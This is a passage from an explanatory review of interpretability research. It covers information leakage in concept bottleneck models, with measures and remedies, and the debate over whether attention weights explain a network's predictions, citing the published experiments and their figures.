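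The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln(ĉ). An encoder that doesn't leak and outputs 0.99 for both species has a concept loss of 0.010. The leaking encoder has losses of 0.105 and 0.223, which average 0.164, so the leak adds about 0.154 to the concept loss. Without the leak, the predictor cannot distinguish the two species, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With the leak, this loss can fall almost to zero. The leaking solution therefore has a lower total loss whenever λ × 0.154 is less than 0.693. This holds for any λ below about 4.5, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds.

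A larger λ shrinks the leak but may not remove it. If the encoder outputs 0.99 and 0.98, the leak still carries 1 bit but raises the concept loss by only 0.005, so λ would have to exceed about 137 before the leak increased the total loss. The predictor would have to react sharply to a difference of 0.01, which is easier if it reads logits. The logit gap between 0.99 and 0.98 is 0.70, almost as large as the 0.81 between 0.9 and 0.8.

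Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and sets the score to 1 for every picture. A predictor that has learned that a high score means the first species will name that species every time. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction was right.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's predicted value carries more information about the answer than its true label does:

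$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

In inter-concept leakage, the predicted value of one concept carries more information about another concept than the true label does:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j),\quad j\neq i$$

The right-hand sides are needed because true concepts are often related to the answer and to each other. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, a score that reflects wing color alone will still carry information about tail color, and only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

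### Ten concepts or one

A model that relies on its concepts should get much worse when it has only one of them. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained models with each of the ten concepts alone and compared them with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the root mean square error, measured in grades.

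| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than would be possible from the true value of that concept alone. Its single score must have contained a good deal of information about the grade that was unrelated to the concept it was supposed to represent, such as bone spurs.

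Margeloiu and colleagues also used a saliency method to compute how much weight the models give to each concept on the bird data. They compared each model's weights with the oracle's using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one, so someone who used the joint model to find out which attributes distinguish a species could easily be misled.

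They concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended, and that sequential training was about as good as the oracle because training does not reward its encoder for learning the answer. But their table hints at a problem, since the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Part of this difference may be harmless, because a predicted value of 1.4 describes a borderline bone spur better than a label of 1 does.

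### Leakage when the encoder never sees the answer

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training also leaks information into the concepts. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data, so both concepts were false for every picture and their true labels could not help tell odd from even. A predictor should therefore have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

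The encoder had learned to give every picture a low score, but the scores still varied because a concept score depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the pictures vary, and that position is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The encoder was not trained to pass on this information, which is a by-product of using graded scores.

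*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same mechanism with a simpler example. Four clusters of points sit at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is "above zero". The answer is yes for the clusters at −1 and 2 and no for the other two, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the answer. But a score that rises with height puts the four clusters in order, and a flexible predictor can then pick out the second and fourth. On data of this kind, a predictor reached 85.6% accuracy using the scores and 49.5% when they were rounded to 0 or 1. On the digits, the corresponding figures were 67.3% and 50.5%.

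If scores leak information in this way, even meaningless concepts should be useful, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that they are. They counted each concept as true if a random weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. With one such concept, a predictor reached 55.8% accuracy from the true concept labels and 59.2% from the encoder's scores. With a hundred, it reached 78.3% from the labels and 92.4% from the scores, not far from the 99% of a model that read the pixels directly.

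The gap in accuracy between the true labels and the scores is due to leakage. The 78.3% comes from the true labels, so leakage doesn't explain it. But a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no facts describe a simple picture quite well, so high accuracy from a long list of concepts is weak evidence that the concepts are relevant.

How much extra information leaks into the concepts also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts themselves. In another artificial dataset, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% when its concept scores were unbounded, and 89.5% when they were squashed to between 0 and 1.

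### A missing concept, and concepts made uncorrelated

Leakage is especially useful to a model when the list of concepts omits something the answer depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts are the numbers' signs, but they gave the model only the first two signs. If those two agree, they determine the answer, but if they differ, the answer depends on the third sign. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%.

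The jointly trained model exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1. To find out how, Mahinpei and colleagues tried to predict each concept from each score. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 means guessing. The two scores predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so they looked like good concept detectors, but each also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. When all three concepts were on the list, there was less to gain from extra information, yet each score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65.

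Adding an unlabelled output to capture whatever the labelled concepts missed did not stop the labelled scores from leaking extra information in this test. The added output did not reliably learn the missing concept.

Another idea is to force the concepts apart. Concept whitening trains a network so that its internal channels are uncorrelated and lines up chosen channels with chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of recognising numbers below 4. They aligned one channel with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without a channel of its own. The trained model passed the purity checks that the inventors of the method had proposed. A small network that read any single channel could nevertheless predict any of the three concepts with more than 95% accuracy. (Always answering "no" would already score about 83%, so this is less dramatic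 than it sounds.)

This happened partly because the purity checks reduce each channel, a small grid of values, to one number, while the rest of the network can use the whole grid. Lack of correlation is also weaker than independence. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square, even though it determines the square. The final weights were also misleading, because the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task but their channels had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. These figures come from one selected training run, because most runs failed to align both concepts well.

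### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

A concept score can also be accurate while depending on the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the concepts in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both independently and jointly trained models, so training the concepts to help predict the answer can't be the whole cause. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that the saliency methods might be unsuitable. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also used saliency maps, and concluded that a part of the bird, such as the bill, doesn't have to be visible for the models to make a prediction about it.

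Changing the picture is a more direct test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) reports how far the concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, moved when parts of the birds were blacked out. Hiding the part that a concept refers to moved its score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. In one picture, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail hidden, presumably from the head and body. The difference was larger in photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Hiding the relevant object there moved the score by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for hiding something unrelated.

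The bird labels make this behaviour easy to learn. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". An encoder that recognises a crow can therefore get all 112 attributes right without detecting any of them separately. It would then partly reverse the intended order of reasoning by inferring the attributes from the species.

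Raman and colleagues also built pictures without this shortcut. Each contained up to eight objects, each independently a triangle or a square. The models identified every shape correctly. The researchers then tuned the pixels outside an object to shift its score as far as possible. The average shift was at least 0.4 for every model and more than 0.9 for networks with seven layers. These are worst cases, but blacking out a different object moved an object's score in a seven-layer model by only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for blacking out the object itself.

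This problem can occur without leakage, and they treat the two as separate. A tail score that the encoder infers from the head may contain no more information than the true tail colour, but it would still be a poor explanation to someone who believes that the model looked at the tail.

### Estimating the leak

Concept accuracy does not detect leakage, so researchers have tried to measure the leaked information directly. This is difficult because mutual information depends on the full distribution of the scores, which must be estimated from samples.

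Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together and ask how much the scores add once the true concepts are known:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid\hat C,C)$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. To estimate the leak, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then take the difference between their average log-losses. In the example with the two black-winged species, the first classifier does no better than chance and the second is always right, so the leak is 1 bit.

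*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as I(Y;X|C) > 0, a similar formula with the input X in place of the scores. I(Y;X|C) depends on the data, not the model. It is an upper bound on leakage as Makonnen and colleagues measure it, because the scores contain no information that wasn't in the input.

Makonnen and colleagues checked their estimate on artificial data with a controlled amount of extra information mixed into the scores. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the true leakage, but they depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true leakage can't be negative. An estimate is negative when the second classifier does worse than the first despite having more information. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, also with artificial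 data, leakage fell as λ rose.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is the excess information about the answer, as a share of all the information the answer contains:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Their interconcept score likewise compares the information shared by two predicted concepts with the information shared by the two true concepts. This differs slightly from the definition of inter-concept leakage above, which relates a predicted concept to a true one. They estimate the shared information without training a classifier. For each example, they find the distance to its third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then count how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone.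 Low counts indicate that the variables are closely related.

One approach can detect leakage that the other misses. In a task where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present, the true concepts determine the answer, so H(Y|C) is zero and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues must be zero too, whatever the encoder does. But when Parisini and colleagues trained a joint model on this task with λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Their measure detects this, but it can miss leakage in other cases because it subtracts one total from another. If an encoder predicts a concept badly and so loses some legitimate information about the answer, an equal amount of leaked information can cancel the loss and leave a score of zero.

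### What the leakage scores revealed

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost identical by the usual measures. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, two joint models, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the answer. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 remained perfect, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two models before any intervention.

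Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy that models lost under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The interconcept score was a somewhat weaker predictor, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.86, three of the eight not statistically significant. For independently trained models with concept scores rounded to 0 or 1, both measures were close to zero, as they should be.

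Measured with these scores, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training, which is the limit of a very large λ, also leaks. Above a λ of about 10, some models failed to learn the task, and in others leakage rose again. Models that passed logits to the predictor leaked more than those that passed probabilities, even at their best setting.

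Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a predictor that was too simple increased it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights. If the answer does not depend linearly on the concepts, training can compensate by distorting the concept scores, and the weights then apply to concepts that no longer mean what their names suggest.

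Leakage is greatest when each concept can carry more information. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, which improves accuracy. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision in these models increased the information each concept carried about the others. Interventions did not reveal the problem, because a model with severe leakage could still respond well to corrected concepts. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on the bird data, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed the accuracy of such models.

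## Concept bottlenecks: repairs, and whether leakage is a fault

A concept score can leak extra information because it is more precise than the concept it stands for, so the simplest repair is to round it. Other repairs give the extra information its own channel, show where it enters, or penalise it. These repairs tend to reduce accuracy most when the list of concepts omits something the answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with such incomplete lists should keep some of the leakage.

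### Rounding the scores

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) replaces the graded or "soft" scores with "hard" concepts, which are either 0 or 1. The encoder and the predictor train independently. For a new picture, the model draws 200 sets of zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities, computes an answer from each set and averages the answers. In the example of the two black-winged species, the predictor learns from labels that are 1 for both, so it cannot learn what 0.9 or 0.8 might mean.

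Hard concepts can cost accuracy even when the list is complete, because the encoder normally predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred picture shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 50%. Separate draws will produce an animal with both in a quarter of cases and an animal with neither in another quarter. Havasi and colleagues therefore use an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier ones into account. Once it has drawn "fur", it can rule out "scales". On the bird photographs, with all 112 concepts:

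| Model | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got every concept right, yet it identified the species as accurately as any other model. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones improved the hard models but made the soft joint models worse.

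The comparison somewhat favours the hard models, because their predictor was a small neural network while the soft models' was linear. The autoregressive model's two figures are also suspiciously close, which could mean that its encoder recognised the species first and inferred the concepts from it. The method is also slower. On hospital records, one pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

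*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that hard concepts can still pass on unintended information if some of them are irrelevant to the task. The hundred random concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues tried are an extreme case.

### A side channel for what the concepts miss

Rounding cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that the predictor reads alongside the named concepts. The model can put the missing information there instead of distorting the named concepts. A user can switch the side channel off to get an answer based only on the named concepts, and a small network then fills in the channel's values from those concepts.

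With the side channel on, the hard model was about as accurate as a soft joint model, and correcting concepts still helped. Turning the channel off reduced accuracy to that of a hard model built without one. But with a side channel, the explanation no longer covers everything the predictor uses. The bird model's 100 unnamed units can carry up to 100 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits.

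To show how much the named concepts leave out, Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score:

$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

It is 1 if the true concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer, and 0 if they contain none of it. For the two black-winged species it is 0.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) object that completeness can be high even when a model relies heavily on its side channel. They replace the side channel's values with ones that do not depend on the input and count how often the model's answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy did poorly on this test, even where the concepts determined the answer and the predictor was flexible enough to use them.

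Some predictors need the side channel even when the list of concepts is complete. If the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear predictor cannot compute it from the concepts, but the side channel can supply the combination already computed. Debot and Marra also trained models with a penalty for answers that change when the side channel is cut. When the task was to judge whether a celebrity's face is young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, most models with simple, readable predictors were accurate if they depended on the side channel and inaccurate if they didn't.

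### Finding the leak with a decision tree

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) use decision trees to identify which decisions depend on the leak, which a single score for the whole model does not show. They first grow a tree from the true yes-or-no concepts. Each branch ends in a group of examples that the tree does not divide further. For each group, they grow a second tree from the encoder's graded scores for the concepts on that branch. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so a new split suggests that the graded scores add information. The drop in entropy at the split measures the leak in bits.

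With 45 of the bird concepts, the first tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by whether the encoder gave "solid breast pattern" a probability of at least 70%. The reader can see that the decision depends on the encoder's confidence, but not what in the picture lowered that confidence.

The method confines the leak to the groups that need it, but loses much of the accuracy that unrestricted leakage would add. The first tree identified 46.5% of the birds and the extended one 47.4%, while a tree that used graded scores throughout reached 55.6%. Jointly trained scores leak more than separately trained ones. In a test on the digits 6, 8 and 9, separately trained scores leaked 0.23 bits and raised accuracy in one group from 44.9% to 57.7%, while jointly trained scores leaked 0.97 bits and raised it to 80.7%.

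### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss. The concept term rewards each score for containing its concept, but no term penalises the score for containing anything else. In principle, a score could encode the whole picture and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept can be read from it.

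They add a penalty on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that score z_j carries about the picture beyond the concept. The encoder's output f_j(x) receives random noise with a variance of 1, and for yes-or-no concepts the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\big(f_j(x)-t_j\big)^2$$

where the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the scores of all black-winged birds towards 3, and the noise blurs whatever differences remain. For example, after the noise, even an ideal predictor could use the logit gap of 0.81 between the two black-winged species to name the right one only 66% of the time.

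The encoder could widen the gap, but that would also raise the penalty. The average penalty, in nats and before weighting by γ, is at least as large as the leaked information, and a leak can lower the answer's loss by at most the information it carries. In theory, once γ exceeds 1, a leak adds more to the weighted penalty than it removes from the answer's loss. Raising the weight λ on the concept loss does not guarantee this.

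The penalty worked best on artificial pictures. In one dataset, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concept list left out the colours of the floor and wall. The scores of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about those colours. With the strongest penalty, this fell to 0%, but accuracy on the shape also fell, from 100% to 30.1%, which is about the accuracy that hard concepts allow. The weakest penalty cut the 18.1% to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%, so the scores must still have carried information about the shape itself.

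On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty reduced the same measure of leakage from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues say the lower accuracy should not count against the method, because the predictions now depend less on information outside the concepts.

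### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this loss of accuracy matters a great deal. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the picture contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack, so I(Y;X|C) is greater than zero. A leak-free model cannot use this information, however well it is trained. For instance, it may be unable to recognise reptiles if nobody listed "scales". He argues that incomplete lists are normal because labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every concept a task will need.

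He calls leakage benign if the extra information is sufficient for the task and separate from whatever an intervention changes. Suppose the representation of each concept has two parts, a concept-aligned part C̄_i, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual R_i, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the residuals together. The two conditions are

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$I(\bar C_i;Y\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(C_i;Y\mid C_{-i})$$

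where the subscript −i means all the concepts except the i-th. Under the first condition, sufficiency, the residuals supply everything about the answer that the true concepts lack. Under the second, localisation, the aligned part contributes as much about the answer as the true concept would. This fails if the residuals duplicate an informative concept, because the aligned part then has nothing to add.

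In the example with the black-winged birds, a benign model would give "black wings" a score of 0.99 for both species and use a separate unit to tell them apart. A birdwatcher could then set the score to 1 without erasing the information that separates the species.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, which measures the error in the answer after every concept has its true value:

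$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output with the true concepts c substituted for its predicted ones. In a plain bottleneck with one score per concept, this output is just c, so the formula reduces to the loss on f(c), which is the loss used to train the predictor in independent training. The intervention loss therefore generalises independent training to models with residuals, where the predictor receives both the true concepts and the extra information and learns to combine them.

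He proves that minimising this loss leads to sufficiency. With a flexible enough predictor, the lowest value it can reach for a given encoder is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The data fix the first term on the right, so the loss can fall only if the residuals carry more of the missing information.

The proof assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that training will tend to produce it, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and it is simpler to use the true concepts where they are supplied than to encode them again elsewhere. In support, he trained a network with no concept loss, only an intervention loss on 22 chosen units. These units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

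### What the bird test shows

His main test kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The leaky model had a linear predictor, the intervention loss, and 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concept scores. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

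Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which units had the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independently trained one. He concludes that the intervention loss makes the leaky model use the concepts much as a leak-free one does.

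These measures do not show that a reader can reconstruct the leaky model's decisions. The gap in accuracy means the two models gave different answers for at least a quarter of the pictures. Yet their concepts were about equally accurate and their largest weights were nearly the same, so a reader who saw only those results would have little reason to suspect the difference.

Large weights are also a poor guide to what decides an answer, because a unit contributes its weight times its value. The concept scores lie between 0 and 1, while the unnamed units' values have no such limits. Small contributions can also add up. For example, 500 units that each add 0.02 to a species' total contribute more than five concepts that each add 1.

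The unnamed units clearly affect the answers. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 true concepts. The leaky model responds well to corrections, which shows that it uses the concepts, but Debot and Marra point out that such a model may still keep a lot of task information in its side channel. Their test, which cuts the side channel and counts the changed answers, would directly measure how much the model relies on it.

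Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful. Experts often only partly explain their own judgements, and he sees no reason to prefer a leak-free model that explains no more than a leaky one and is far less accurate. He also complains that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a testable definition of the word.

But we can test whether a reader can reconstruct the model's answer, and by that test the leak-free model explains more. Anyone with its 22 scores and its weights can calculate its answer exactly. The answer is often wrong because the concepts don't determine the species, but the scores and weights still explain how the model reached it. A birdwatcher who wants the right name and a way to correct mistakes may reasonably prefer the leaky model. But an auditor can't rule out that the leaky model uses a forbidden factor, because the factor could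 be in its 500 unnamed units.

### Unfamiliar pictures

The extra information can also become misleading when the pictures differ from those in training. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to the bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. A plain bottleneck model was then as accurate as on clean pictures, since the corrections replaced everything its predictor received. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate, even with every concept corrected, because the noise had distorted the leaked information and the corrections didn't replace it.

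Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed representation plus a residual that depends on the picture, and multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p̂), where H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. This keeps 92% of the residual at a predicted probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. The method relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar pictures, as it was in their tests. If the model is confidently wrong about one, most of the distorted residual gets through.

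In his 2026 defence, Espinosa Zarlenga calls safety concerns of this kind legitimate and does not try to refute them. He argues that neural networks in general are prone to learning misleading shortcuts. They are, but the noise experiment shows a problem that the plain bottleneck model did not have.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The intervention loss measures whether the answer is right only after someone has corrected every concept, which few users would do with a list of fifty. Suppose the answer depends on whether a bird's wings and tail are the same color, and bad light makes a model call both brown when both are black. The answer is still right because the two colors match. If a user corrects only the wings, the colors no longer match and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the tail as well makes the answer right again.

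In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that corrections can do arbitrarily great harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision. The two conditions restrict where the information is, but the harm depends on how the predictor's output changes when one part of its input changes and the rest stays fixed. Part of this point was already in the original defence, which described benign leakage as necessary for a model that is both accurate and correctable, but not enough by itself.

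In their bird experiment, they trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some stage higher than with no corrections. These increases were small. The largest during correction averaged 0.0054 in the task loss, compared with an increase of 0.0198 from correcting all the concepts in models trained without the intervention loss. The harm was greater when the concept sets were less complete, which is also when the case for leakage is strongest.

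Verghese and colleagues propose a further term that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

Here ℓ_S is the task loss after correcting the concepts in a random set S, and i is one more concept. This term cannot change the concept scores, so training can only adapt the predictor and the side channel. Adding it reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

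### Concept lists for language models

The dispute matters even more for language models, because no practical list of concepts could determine the next word of a text. Espinosa Zarlenga extends his argument to concept models built on foundation models, large general-purpose networks from which developers can extract concepts automatically. He considers the resulting lists inherently incomplete, because the network represents far more than the listed concepts.

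He compares his proposal with steering, in which researchers find a feature inside a language model that responds to a single concept and change that feature to alter the model's behaviour. These researchers accept that the rest of the network carries other information and try only to confine the concept to a known place, which is roughly his localisation condition. People could use such a concept layer to adjust a language model's output, but they could not treat the named concepts as a full account of why the model chose a particular word.

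## Attention weights as explanations, before and after they are trained

A concept bottleneck needs extra labels and a redesigned layer, but many language networks already have attention weights, which look like an explanation. These weights set how much each word's vector contributes to a sum inside the network. Researchers often display them as a heat map over the text and read the darkest words as the ones that decided the answer. Training can make this reading more accurate, but it can also change the heat map without changing which words the network uses.

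### From scores to weights

Take a network that judges whether the phrase "the dull film" is positive or negative. An encoder turns each word into a vector h_t, which is a list of numbers. The attention layer gives each vector a score s_t, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\qquad c=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

If the scores are 0, 2 and 1, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The final layer computes the answer from the weighted sum c.

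For simplicity, let each vector be a single number, with negative numbers for negative sentiment. Suppose the encoder processes each word on its own and outputs 0, −3 and 0. The weighted sum is then about −2, and all of it comes from "dull". If we swapped the weights of "the" and "dull", the sum would be only −0.27, so the heat map correctly identifies the important word in this case.

But most encoders read each word in context, so information about "dull" also gets into the vectors for "the" and "film". Suppose the encoder outputs −2 for all three words. The weighted sum is −2 again, but now any set of weights would give the same result. The heat map still shows "dull" as the darkest word, although moving its weight to "the" would not change the sum.

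An attention weight can also mislead because a vector's contribution depends on its size as well as its weight. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of −200 contributes about as much as a weight of 0.67 on a vector of −3.

### Other weights, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text.

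One comparison measure was the gradient, which indicates how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order. With a simpler encoder that processed each word on its own, it was about 0.65. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation was about 0.1 with the first encoder and 0.65 with the simpler one.

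Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original heat map made "waste" look decisive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Shuffling this review's weights at random moved the output by a median of only 0.006. One exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

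Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In networks that weigh the sentences of a text, usually ten or fewer, the decision stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts whether they removed the sentence with the highest weight or a random one.

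They also removed vectors one at a time until the decision changed, first in order of attention weight, starting with the highest, and then in order of gradient. In every network whose encoder mixed in context, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks without an encoder, far fewer removals changed the decision, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers therefore suggest that the encoder's mixing of context is a large part of the problem.

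Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no network had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. The film reviews in their data average 179 words, so a typical review has about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. It is unsurprising that many sets of weights preserve it. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

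They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they fixed every attention weight at the same value, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Attention can't explain much in a network that works about as well without it, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

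Next, they trained a complete second network, a, to give the same predictions as the original network, b, with weights as different as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, and KL the difference between the weights. Training a network this way is much harder than searching for new weights for each text, because the same parameters have to work for every text. It still succeeded on film reviews. With λ at 0.001, the second network's F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and the average distance between their weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. For a given change in the weights, the predictions changed more than in Jain and Wallace's search, so the earlier paper had exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights without changing the predictions.

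Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that reads each word on its own and combines the words using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Single review sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
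| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Second, adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

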